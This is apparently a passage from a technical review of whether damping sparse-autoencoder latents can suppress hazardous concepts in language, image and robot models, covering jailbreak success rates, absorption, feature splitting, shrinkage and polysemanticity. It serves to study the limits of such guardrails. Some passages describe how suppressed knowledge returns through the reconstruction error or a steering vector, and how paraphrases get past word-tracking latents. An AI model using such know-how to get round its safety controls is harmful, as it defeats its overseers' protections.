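| Robot model and defence | Dangerous tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, none | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA, safety prompt | 41.2% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA, damping | 7.8% | 75.8% |
| π0.5, none | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| π0.5, safety prompt | 44.5% | 69.2% |
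| π0.5, damping | 9.1% | 76.9% |

Damping cut the success rate of jailbreaks that rewrite the instruction from 73.8% to 6.3% on a Llama model. Attacks aimed at how the robot generates its actions succeeded 50.3% of the time with no defence and 19.5% with damping, which was little better than the 20.3% with an earlier defence.

On longer tasks in which risks emerge along the way, damping lowered task success from 66.5% to 59.2%. Wen and colleagues report that "safe success" rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. They define it as the share of tasks that meet both the goal and the safety conditions, but that can't be right, because 72.5% is more than the 59.2% of tasks that met the goal. If it is instead the share of successful tasks that were also safe, then safe successes rose from about 18% of all tasks to about 43%.

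Damping only the riskiest concept achieved most of the reduction in successful jailbreaks, leaving 8.2% successful, compared with 6.0% for eight concepts and 5.8% for 32. The harm weights mainly helped preserve harmless behaviour. With every concept weighted equally, the guardrail still stopped most dangerous tasks, but success on the longer tasks fell from 59.2% to 52.1%. In another test, damping one concept at a time cut unsafe actions involving that concept by 57 percentage points on average and lowered success on similar harmless tasks by 1.4 points. Some of those harmless tasks don't involve the object, so the small loss doesn't show that a robot could still use a knife to slice bread.

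None of this is direct evidence about SAEs. Wen and colleagues describe their method as learning "sparse, interpretable dictionaries", but they trained no autoencoder. They started with named concepts and found a direction for each. This meant they didn't have to find a latent that matched the concept, but their guardrail can't cover a hazard that nobody listed. A dictionary built for one set of tasks also worked less well on another set, where 27.6% of dangerous tasks were still carried out, compared with 10.9% when the dictionary was built for that set.

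The directions that PCA finds seem to carry the intended meaning. For each of seven concepts, Wen and colleagues retrieved the ten new examples with the largest coefficient. On average 88% matched the concept, against 26% for random directions. This result wasn't obvious in advance, because PCA normally subtracts the average first, which would remove what all the knife instructions have in common and leave their differences.

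*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also train actual SAEs on robot models. The second uses the latents to detect and explain failures, which is closer to the role Cassano and colleagues recommend.

The robot results are still relevant to the evidence from text because reducing coefficients to 40% of their value worked in robots, while zeroing latents failed on both hazardous biology questions and objects in images. The difference could come from the directions, from editing just before the output, or from the task, since a small change may be enough to make a robot's dangerous plan fail. In all three settings, damaged output can be scored as successful suppression. A robot that fumbles the gasoline can counts as safe, a spoiled picture counts as a removed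 horse, and a wrong answer letter counts as forgotten biology. Researchers systematically inspected the suppressed output only in the image experiments, where they found damage in about half the pictures.

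## What can a latent isolate, and what lies outside it?

Language is an especially clear test of damping because it is easy to see whether a model is writing in French. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, suppressed latents that respond to a single language and tested how well the model could write, understand and translate that language. Suppressing one French latent stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact.

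"Shallow" here means the edit biased the model's output without changing its stored knowledge. That is enough for an operator who only wants answers in English, but it is less reassuring when the unwanted concept is a piece of knowledge. A model that no longer writes in French can presumably still summarise a French document in English, and a model that no longer writes about toxins might still use its knowledge of them in answers on other subjects.

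Retraining can be shallow too. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that training models to forget certain facts mostly changed their later layers. Adding a single steering vector during generation brought back 50% of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

Language is also a favourable case because translations of a sentence differ in little besides language, which makes the right latent easy to find. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one latent at one layer of two Gemma models switched the output from one language to another in up to 90% of cases. Most topics an operator would want to suppress have no such parallel texts, and their latents cover them less completely. A latent can miss parts of a concept even when it responds only to that concept, so incomplete coverage is a separate problem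 from latents that mix several concepts.

### Splitting into narrower latents

A concept with one latent in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this using the first letters of words, because the correct letter is known for every token. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, it reported two latents for words beginning with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. An operator who found and zeroed only the lowercase latent would not affect "London".

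To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03 (out of 1), they counted that latent as part of the same concept. The second latent gave a clear gain for L but almost none for N. Splits were more common in SAEs that allowed fewer active latents per token.

Splitting does little harm if the operator finds all the resulting latents, and it can help, since narrower latents allow a more precise edit. Hatua and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented authors, then damped the latents most specific to one author. They divided the rise in prediction loss on that author by the rise on the authors the model was meant to remember, so a higher ratio means a more selective edit.

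| Model | Ratio with 4,000 latents | Ratio with 64,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two largest models a lot and the smallest not at all. Hatua and colleagues damped at least 50 latents at a time, so they could damp many of the latents that a concept was split across, which an operator who damps one or two could not do. Some of the gain may also come from better reconstruction, since larger dictionaries usually have a smaller reconstruction error. Their method discards this error, which raises the loss on both kinds of text and pulls the ratio toward 1.

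### Absorption

A harder problem arises when a general latent seems to cover every case but misses some. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B, number 6510, that is active on most words beginning with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. It is not active on the word "short", but a different latent, 1085, is active on that word in all its spellings.

Latent 1085 also carries the information that the word begins with S. Its decoder direction points about a fifth as much along the S direction as latent 6510's does, but the latent is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues zeroed latents one at a time on this token, latent 1085 affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than any other. Once they removed the S component from its decoder direction, zeroing the latent had no significant effect.

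They call this absorption, and it follows from training an SAE to use few latents. Every "short" begins with S, so an SAE can store both facts in one latent. Suppose the two concepts have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are present at strength 1:

| How the SAE encodes "short" | Active latents | Sum of their values | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" separately | 2 | 2 | Exact |
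| One latent for both together | 1 | 1.41 | Exact |

The second code has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or sums their values. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a small SAE trained on four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, it learned a general latent that switched off whenever the specific one was active.

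Suppose a guardrail damps an SAE's general latent for explosives, but that latent does not activate on "dynamite", where a dynamite latent activates instead. Damping the general latent then has no effect on that word. Damping the dynamite latent as well would fix this, but it would also damage an answer about how Alfred Nobel made a fortune.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including top-k ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only tokens on which the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates.

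*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) shows roughly how many latents an operator would have to find. In a top-k SAE with 65,000 latents, 40 of them active per token, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Absorption explained 50% to 71% of the words that a letter's main latent missed in the sparser top-k SAEs, but only 19% over all the SAEs studied. Sometimes the model itself represents the concept weakly. Among Indonesian verbs with two common prefixes, the main latents missed 327 whose first letter a simple classifier could still identify from the activation, and absorption explained only 7 of these misses.

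Context can also stop a latent from activating. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that some latents stop activating when an adjective is added to a prompt. Absorption, in which a latent for the more specific phrase takes over, may contribute but can't fully explain this, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption did not lose latents at a clearly different rate. The latents that stopped activating also had slightly worse automatic explanations than those that stayed active.

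### One latent for a whole family

The general latent can also win, leaving the specific concepts without latents of their own. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this is the cheaper code. (They call it absorption too, although the specific concepts are now the ones that disappear.) Suppose each fruit's direction is a shared "fruit" direction of length 1 plus a part of length α that distinguishes it from other fruits. If k fruits are active at once, and each active latent costs λ, the total costs are

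```
one latent per fruit:      λk            (exact reconstruction)
one latent for "fruit":    λ + α²k       (the distinguishing parts are lost)

"fruit" is cheaper when    λ > α²k / (k − 1)
```

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two fruits and 0.33 for four. If only one fruit is ever active at a time, the shared latent never gives a lower loss. Concepts that often appear together, like the items in a list, are therefore the most likely to lose their separate latents.

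An operator who wanted to suppress only apples would have to damp the "fruit" latent, which would also affect bananas and pears. This might not even suppress apples well, because the information that distinguishes them from other fruit is in the reconstruction error. If the edit keeps that error, zeroing the latent removes only what apples share with other fruit.

The formula predicted the switch accurately in simulations on synthetic data. In public SAEs for Pythia-160m, the decoder directions for real word families followed the predicted ordering, with partial rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on held-out families. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added a family's direction to the model's activations, the category's name became more likely, but adding the direction for a member of the family had the same median effect. So even a dictionary with a separate "fruit" latent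 would not give the operator sole control over the idea of fruit.

### Near-duplicate latents

Two latents can have almost the same decoder direction but become active in different contexts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs, counting two latents as redundant if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter by average share of total activity had 1.64 times as many redundant counterparts as the average active latent.

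One pair comes from an SAE for Pythia-160M. The first latent is active on "the", and the second on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In the test text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activation in prompts where neither latent was active. The first raised the model's score for "aim" by 0.56 and the second by 0.61.

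They call this arrangement sharding, and give the example of a dictionary with several latents for colour, each active only in certain contexts. Zeroing one would remove colour from its contexts and leave it in the others. Unlike in absorption, neither latent in a pair has to be more general than the other. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active in mostly separate places, and in 15.3% one latent was active mostly where the other was also active.

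The usual ways of choosing latents can easily miss a duplicate. If the forget set contains only the context that activates one latent, the other gets a low score because it never activates. Comparing the chosen latent's decoder direction with the rest of the dictionary would find the duplicate and takes very little computation. The operator would still have to test what each similar latent does, since two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 can still have real differences in meaning.

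### Shrinkage when concepts overlap

A latent can also match the right concept but have too low a value. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for a simplified SAE that has no offset or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. The paper assumes superposition, with concepts stored in opposed pairs or regular polygons. An optimal encoder then measures the activation along each concept's true direction and replaces negative results with zero.

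In their first example, concept A has its own direction, while B and C point in opposite directions along a shared line. The activation has two entries, A and B − C, so with these strengths it is (0.5, 0.2):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Value of its latent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

B is the strongest concept in the text, but A's latent has the highest value, and C's is zero. The result can be even worse for three concepts at 120 degrees to one another. If their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their latents' values are 0.3, 0 and 0.

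If B is the unwanted concept, removing it completely would leave only C, so the second entry should go from 0.2 to −0.8. Zeroing B's latent lowers the entry only to 0, a fifth of the necessary change. Setting the latent to −0.8 would give the right activation, so shrinkage is another possible reason why negative clamping works where zeroing fails. But the right clamp depends on the strength of C, which can't be determined from the latents. If C is the unwanted concept, its latent is already zero, so damping it has no effect.

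A better encoder would not solve this, because a text with B at 0.2 and no C produces exactly the same activation, and nothing that reads only this activation can tell the two texts apart. This also means that C's influence on later layers is already partly cancelled, so missing C is less serious than it looks from the numbers.

The theory guarantees exact recovery only when concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together. It is an open question how often real activations come close to that condition. Models also have many more dimensions than these examples in which to separate concepts.

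The L1 penalty causes a separate shrinkage problem, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues addressed with the gated SAE. It determines which latents are active in one step and estimates their values in another. Neither this design nor top-k removes the shrinkage caused by overlapping concepts, because that loss happens before the activation reaches the SAE.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

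The reconstruction error can hold part of a concept, and its size varies widely between public SAEs. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) measured it at the last prompt token in three models. The error's length was 4% to 10% of the activation's in Gemma 3 4B, 27% to 55% in Qwen3.5 9B and 45% to 74% in Llama 3.1 8B.

Even the accurate Gemma SAEs gave little control over one important behaviour. Qian and Scherrer gave the model translation tasks that it did badly, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with one from a task it did well, such as Hindi to English. Around layers 15 and 16, this switched the output to English, even when the new activation came from an unrelated sentence. Adding a fixed vector, the difference between the two tasks' average activations, also worked. Depending on the language pair and the method,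 76% to 97% of outputs were in English.

They then tried to get the same result with SAE latents. At each layer, they selected 3 to 7 latents whose top-activating examples matched the languages involved. They removed the latents for the original task, added the ones for English, or did both. The share of English outputs stayed at 0% to 5%, the same as without an edit. Making the edit four times as strong or using up to 100 latents did not help.

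The dictionary represents the switch poorly at the layers where it happens. A weighted sum of 50 decoder directions could reproduce 80% of the switching vector (by squared length) at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15, where even 100 directions reached only 54%. The rest must be spread over other latents or lie outside the dictionary. A low overall reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that a small set of latents captures a particular behaviour.

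This does not contradict the success with French. Qian and Scherrer edited a single activation before the model began to answer, while a guardrail edits every token it processes. They were also trying to induce a language, which may be harder than suppressing one. Their failure applies only to the latents they selected from one family of SAEs, and a different dictionary might contain better ones.

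### Latents that track words

A latent named for a concept may respond only to the words that usually express it. The best-known example comes from SHIFT, a 2024 method for removing unwanted cues from a classifier. The classifier reads the activations of a small Pythia model and decides whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. In its training data, gender and profession always went together, so it learned to rely on gender and was only 63% accurate on balanced data. A person then picked out the latents that seemed to concern gender, and zeroing 55 of them raised accuracy to 88.5%.

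Researchers who repeated the experiment found that most of this came from ten latents at the embedding, the first vector the model assigns to each token. No layer has added context at that point, so these latents can only identify the token itself, such as "she" or "Mrs".

| Latents zeroed | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
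| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

The worst group is whichever combination of gender and profession the classifier gets wrong most often. The researchers also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training the classifier, which reached 86.5% without an SAE.

They criticized the task, which anyone can solve by removing a few words, and not SHIFT itself. The result does not show that latents in later layers also track only words, but it makes success on such a task weak evidence that a latent captures a concept. A guardrail whose bioweapons latent tracks only the word "anthrax" would pass a test made of questions that use the word, but miss a question that describes the bacterium without naming it.

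### Affecting a behaviour and being necessary for it

For closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, Qian and Scherrer found that 50 decoder directions at layers 24 and 25 captured 91% to 95% of the difference between a pair, but changing the latents at one token did not switch the language. Even replacing the whole activation at that token switched only 6% to 7% of outputs, compared with 0% to 3% with no edit. The model may choose the language at other tokens or over several layers.

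*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 22 latents in each of two Gemma models. All of them had turned up in four separate searches for latents involved in translation. Only one in each model behaved as expected, consistently improving translation when amplified and worsening it when removed. Removing another latent lowered a translation score by 8 to 15 points, but amplifying it also lowered the score slightly. An operator could not use that latent to improve translation, but might find it very useful for suppressing translation.

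For damping, then, the relevant test is removal. The French latent passes it for writing French and fails it for understanding French.

Passing does not prove that the model needs the latent to produce the behaviour. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, June 2026) showed that suppressed behaviour can return, mostly through the reconstruction error, while the latents stay clamped. Damping a latent can therefore change what a model does in ordinary use even if the behaviour does not always depend on that latent. To find out whether it does, operators need to test the guardrail on wordings, contexts and languages that they did not use to choose the latent.

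## Why do polysemantic latents resist suppression?

A latent has a single value on each token, and damping can change only that value. If the latent represents both an unwanted concept and a wanted one, damping it weakens both. It also removes less of the unwanted concept than one might expect.

### One latent for two concepts

Suppose a model represents explosives by a direction *a* and baking by a direction *b*. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so the activation doesn't mix the two. But the SAE has only one latent for both. Its decoder direction is d = (a + b)/√2, halfway between the two, and its encoder measures the activation along the same direction. There is no offset, and no other latent is active.

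A text about explosives produces the activation 4a. The latent's value is 4/√2, about 2.83, so it contributes 2.83d = 2a + 2b, leaving a reconstruction error of 2a − 2b. If the operator zeroes the latent and keeps the error, half of the explosives signal survives, and the activation now includes −2b, a negative amount of baking, although the text has nothing to do with baking.

| Edit to the shared latent | Explosives only | Baking only | Both |
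|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4a | 4b | 4a + 4b |
| Damping to 20% | 2.4a − 1.6b | 2.4b − 1.6a | 0.8a + 0.8b |
| Zeroing | 2a − 2b | 2b − 2a | 0 |
| Clamping at −2.83 | −4b | −4a | −2a − 2b |

If the operator multiplies the latent by g, a text about explosives alone keeps (1 + g)/2 of its explosives signal, and a text about baking alone keeps the same share of its baking signal. No value of g can therefore suppress one signal more than the other. Removing the explosives signal completely requires g = −1, which here is the same as the clamp at −2.83, and this also removes the baking signal completely.

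A more elaborate rule for the new value doesn't help if it depends only on this latent's current value. The latent has a value of 2.83 for both 4a and 4b, so constant damping, graded damping and clamping each make the same change to both activations.

Without the reconstruction error, zeroing the latent would remove all of the explosives signal, but also all of the baking signal. Even with no edit, 4a would decode to 2a + 2b, which contains as much baking as explosives.

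The problem here is that the dictionary has no latent for *a*. Subtracting the activation's component along *a* would turn 4a into 0 and leave 4b unchanged. But the information that distinguishes explosives from baking is all in the reconstruction error, which damping doesn't change.

### When a trigger can help

The clamp at −2.83 removes explosives from a text about explosives. It also ruins the model's representation of baking, but such a text rarely needs it. If the two concepts occur in different texts, the operator can therefore accept a crude edit, as long as a trigger applies it only to texts about the concept being suppressed.

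The trigger can't rely on the shared latent alone, since a cake recipe activates it as much as bomb-making instructions do. It needs other latents, but these can be polysemantic too. Suppose one latent mixes explosives with baking, a second mixes explosives with football, and a third mixes explosives with tax law. A recipe activates only the first, while a text about explosives activates all three. Requiring at least two of them to activate on the same token would therefore separate the texts. Muhamed and colleagues' trigger can't apply this rule, because it counts each token once, however many latents activate on it.

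*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), previously called ConceptGuard, tested rules of this kind. It uses latents from a small Llama model to decide whether to block a prompt and edits nothing. When any one of 134 latents was enough to block a prompt, the guardrail caught 92.8% of harmful prompts but also blocked 91.2% of harmless ones. Requiring eight latents to exceed their thresholds on the same token caught 78.8% of harmful prompts and blocked 21.6% of harmless ones. The combination was much more specific than any single latent, but it still blocked far too many harmless prompts, and results on new prompts would probably be worse because these are the best of many settings.

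A better trigger might have helped in one case from image generation. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tried to remove one combination of object and style, such as dogs in Cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in Cartoon style. SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's SAE method, removed the combination from 63% of pictures but scored only 17% on whether the style survived on other objects. A latent for the cartoon style is active on cartoon dogs, but suppressing it also affects cartoon flowers.

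Kim and colleagues then trained an SAE with labels for each combination, so that different combinations would activate different latents. They chose and suppressed latents as before. Removal rose to 94% and the style score to 93%, which is good evidence that shared latents caused most of the damage. Their approach requires the operator to know the combination before training the SAE. A trigger that required both a dog latent and a cartoon latent might have spared the flowers without new training, but they did not test one.

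### When it cannot

Suppose a text contains both concepts, such as a safety manual on flour dust explosions in bakeries. The activation is 4a + 4b, and the shared latent reconstructs it exactly, with a value of 5.66. Damping scales both concepts by g, and zeroing removes both entirely. A trigger determines only whether this edit is made, so even with a trigger that is never wrong, the operator must either leave the explosives concept in place or suppress the bakery concept along with it.

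*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), which uses SAEs to erase concepts from image generators, reports a similar result. Suppressing nudity sometimes removed the whole person from the picture. Other prompts still produced intact people, so the method had not erased people in general. But every picture of nudity contains a person, and the edit did not always separate the two.

A better dictionary would not solve all of this, because the model itself may also entangle concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that the way text-to-image models learn makes this inevitable, since a visual concept is associated with many words besides its own name. On a score where lower means more damage to other concepts, STEREO, an erasure method that doesn't use an SAE, got 31.96 when it erased castles, which had low entanglement, and 1.81 when it erased dogs, which had high entanglement. Some weaker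 methods did less damage and suppressed horses when the prompt named them, but still produced horses when the prompt mentioned only things that usually accompany them.

### Why training mixes concepts

An SAE's training loss rewards low error and few active latents. It contains no term for whether a latent represents one concept or several. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when this makes mixed latents the better solution. They use three quantities:

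```
R = average number of active latents             (rate)
D = average squared length of the error          (distortion)
P = average over latents of 1 − max_l cos²(latent, concept l)
```

Computing P requires knowing the true concept directions. P compares each latent with the concept it matches best, so a latent that points exactly along one concept scores 0. The explosives-and-baking latent has a squared cosine of ½ with each concept, so it scores ½. An equal mixture of k concepts at right angles to each other scores 1 − 1/k.

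When a latent's encoder and decoder directions match and only its main concept is present, this score is the share of that concept that survives zeroing. An uneven mixture is therefore much less harmful than an even one. If the shared latent pointed along 4a + b instead of a + b, its score would be 1/17, and zeroing it would remove 94% of the signal from a text about explosives but only 6% from a text about baking.

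Mencattini and colleagues first prove that, under a fixed limit on D, tightening a limit on P can never reduce the required R. The proof needs almost no assumptions, because a tighter limit only rules out some of the SAEs that were allowed before. But the required R could stay the same, so the result doesn't show that greater purity requires a higher R.

To measure the cost, they make four simplifying assumptions:

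- The true concept directions are at right angles to one another.
- A concept is either absent or present at strength 1.
- The SAE has no offsets.
- Each latent is a plain sum of concepts, with no fractional weights, and the reconstruction adds concepts at full strength.

Under these assumptions, a purely monosemantic SAE that writes only concepts that are present obeys an exact law:

```
D + R = expected number of active concepts
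```

Each concept in a text either has an active latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. If texts have three active concepts on average and the SAE uses two latents, the average squared error is 1. Better training can't reduce the sum of the rate and the error.

A polysemantic latent can. Take a top-k SAE with k = 1 and two concepts that always occur together:

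| Dictionary | Active latents (R) | Error (D) | R + D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One merged latent for a + b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the SAE can activate only one latent, it misses one of the two concepts when they have separate latents, but the merged latent writes both. Separate latents could also reach zero error, but only with two active.

If two concepts really did always occur together, merging them would be harmless, since no text would need one without the other. The trouble comes from concepts that occur together often but not always. Mencattini and colleagues solve the case of three concepts *a*, *b* and *c* and a dictionary of two latents. Suppose the best pure dictionary has latents for *b* and *c*. Replacing the *b* latent with a merged a + b latent gives a lower error when

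```
k = 1:   P(a and b together)  >  P(b alone)
k = 2:   P(a and b together)  >  P(b without a)
```

In both lines, "together" includes texts that also contain *c*. If *a* and *b* occur together in 5% of texts, *b* occurs alone in 3%, and *b* occurs with *c* but not *a* in 4%, then merging is better at k = 1, because 5% is more than 3%, but worse at k = 2, because 5% is less than the combined 7%. Allowing more active latents thus reduces the pressure to merge. A larger dictionary also reduces it, because with a latent for every concept and a large enough k, separate latents reconstruct everything exactly.

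The merged latent in this comparison is active only when both of its concepts are present. Damping it would not affect a text about explosives alone, because no latent represents explosives there. The latent in the first example is active on either concept, and damping it removes half of the signal. Real encoders can behave either way, depending on their thresholds.

### Does it take correlation, or only co-occurrence?

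Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that SAEs mix concepts when the dictionary is too small. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two artificial concepts at right angles. If the concepts occurred independently, the latent represented only the first. If the second occurred only alongside the first, the latent mixed in some of the second, about a quarter as much as of the first. If the two tended to avoid each other, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second, so damping it would remove the first concept and add a little of the second.

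Chanin and colleagues attribute mixing to correlation between concepts, whereas Mencattini and colleagues argue that only co-occurrence matters and give an example of mixing with zero correlation. The offset may explain the disagreement. In a simple case, there is one latent without an offset and two concepts, each present in a share p of texts and both present together in a share q. A latent that represents only one concept has an average error of p, because it misses the other concept whenever that concept occurs. An evenly mixed latent has an error of ½ when one concept occurs alone and 0 when both occur, which averages to p − q. Any overlap therefore favours mixing, and even independent concepts overlap by chance.

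Chanin and colleagues' SAE had a learnable offset. When the concepts were independent, the offset stored the average amount of the concept that had no latent, which removed the advantage of mixing. Most real SAEs also have an offset, so correlation is probably the better guide to which concepts they mix, at least in this simple setting.

They also looked for mixing in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and training it further. If an old latent had partly covered a concept that now had its own latent, the old one should lose that part. They found more of this loss than chance would produce at every size they tested on Gemma 2 2B, from 128 latents to 65,536, and far more in dictionaries of about 4,000 or fewer. In a separate test, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that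 direction represented the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. Before the addition, turning down the "rel" latent would also have slightly reduced stylesheets.

Mencattini and colleagues' theory leaves out much of what makes real activations difficult. For example, it assumes that concept directions are at right angles, which can't be true of all of them under superposition. One simulation dropped this assumption by placing 20 concepts in six dimensions, and the tradeoff remained. In another, a dictionary that began almost monosemantic moved toward mixtures during training as its error fell. The exact law probably doesn't hold for real SAEs, but the pressure to merge concepts seems likely to exist in them.

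Training is most likely to merge concepts that often appear in the same text, which is where a trigger helps least. Harmful biology, for example, mostly appears alongside ordinary biology.

### Does a larger dictionary separate the concepts?

If latents mix concepts because there are too few of them, larger dictionaries should allow more selective edits. In Hatua and colleagues' experiments with invented authors, selectivity improved with dictionary size in every model except GPT-2 Small. They measured selectivity as the rise in loss on the forgotten author divided by the rise on the others.

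To find out why, they listed the latents active on each of the two kinds of text. They divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one, which gives an overlap between 0 and 1. They calculated this overlap for the 2,048 latents that most favoured the forgotten author, and again for all latents with any real activity.

| Model | Selectivity, 4K → 64K latents | Overlap, top 2,048 | Overlap, all active latents |
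|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 → 2.03 | 0.885 → 0.995 | 0.960 → 0.964 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 → 3.48 | 0.972 → 0.455 | 0.902 → 0.805 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 → 5.52 | 0.899 → 0.468 | 0.902 → 0.801 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 → 6.06 | 0.909 → 0.739 | 0.944 → 0.331 |

The overall pattern fits the explanation. Selectivity improved in the three models where overlap fell, but not in GPT-2 Small, where overlap stayed high. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary helps only if the model contains separable structure.

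But the third column exaggerates the effect, because the top 2,048 latents are half of the smallest dictionary and only about 3% of the largest. Half a dictionary is bound to include many general latents, while the top 3% can be mostly specific ones, so overlap in this group could fall even if the typical latent became no purer. Hatua and colleagues added the last column to address this, and there overlap in the two larger GPT-2 models falls by only about 0.1.

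GPT-2 Medium fits the explanation worst. Its top-2,048 overlap fell by more than half, the most of any model, but its selectivity rose by only 36%. By the broader measure, overlap in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large started at the same value and fell by nearly the same amount, yet selectivity rose fivefold in GPT-2 Large. Llama also departs from the pattern. Between 4,000 and 16,000 latents, its top-2,048 overlap rose slightly, but its selectivity still rose from 3.08 to 4.35.

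Even the modest gain in GPT-2 Medium is doubtful. The uncertainty on its final selectivity is ±0.86, much wider than for any other entry. A few cases in which the retained text hardly changed can also inflate an average of ratios. When Hatua and colleagues instead took the ratio of the changes in median perplexity (the exponential of the loss), it was 2.5 for GPT-2 Medium at the smallest size and 2.4 at the largest, and never went above 2.7.

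The separate changes in perplexity show another complication:

| Model | Rise on forgotten author, 4K → 64K | Rise on retained authors, 4K → 64K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94.3 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 20.6 → 108.7 | 12.7 → 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.2 → 132.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

In the two models whose selectivity improved most, larger dictionaries did more damage to the retained authors, nearly eight times as much in Llama. Selectivity improved because damage to the forgotten author grew faster. In the smaller models, the same procedure had a much weaker effect on both the retained and forgotten authors. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of dictionary size and edit strength. Reducing the edit strength in Llama might give good suppression with little damage, but Hatua and colleagues did not compare the dictionaries at equal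 suppression or equal damage.

For the GPT-2 models, Hatua and colleagues also reduced the weight of the sparsity penalty in proportion to the dictionary's size. Because the penalty is averaged over the latents, the penalty per unit of activity was about 256 times smaller in the largest dictionary than in the smallest. In Mencattini and colleagues' theory, a weaker limit on the number of active latents reduces the pressure to merge concepts, so some of the gain may come from the weaker penalty rather than the extra latents. But GPT-2 Small had the same change in penalty and did not benefit.

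Overlap is also an imperfect measure of polysemanticity. A latent for birthplaces would activate on every author's biography and count as shared, although it represents a single concept. Such a latent is too general for this task, but it needs a different remedy than one that mixes unrelated concepts. Hatua and colleagues also trained the SAEs only on text about the retained authors, so no latent could have specialized in an author they wanted the model to forget.

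### How mixed are the latents in practice?

Aswal and Hudelot trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 latents had more than negligible average activity. With help from GPT-4.1, they sorted these into 339 that responded to punctuation, filler or stock phrases and 134 that responded to meaningful words. For each of the 134, they then took ten of the prompts that activated it most and noted the categories of harm those prompts belonged to.

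| Category of harm | Latents, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Illegal or dangerous acts | 131 |
| Hateful or discriminatory speech | 87 |
| Breaches of privacy or data security | 74 |
| False or misleading information | 70 |
| Risks to users' mental health or safety | 34 |
| No category | 27 |

Every latent fell into more than one category, averaging slightly more than three. Taken at face value, this means an operator can't suppress one kind of harm by damping one latent. An operator who zeroed all the latents for illegal activities would zero nearly every meaningful latent in the dictionary.

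But the count of 131 reflects the breadth of the category, which covers everything from shoplifting and air pollution to terrorism, more than it reflects the latents. One matching prompt among the ten is enough to assign a latent to the category. If the category covers 32% of the prompts, a latent unrelated to it would still have a 98% chance of inclusion (1 − 0.68¹⁰), the same as the observed share of 131 out of 134. Aswal and Hudelot themselves attribute the count to the large number of labels in the category and the resulting bias in their data.

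The words that activate individual latents are better evidence of mixing. One latent that they classify as meaningful is most active on words including "market", "vulnerabilities", "screenplay", "animals" and "cleaning". This SAE was trained on only about 1.2 million tokens, so its latents may be more mixed than those of most SAEs.

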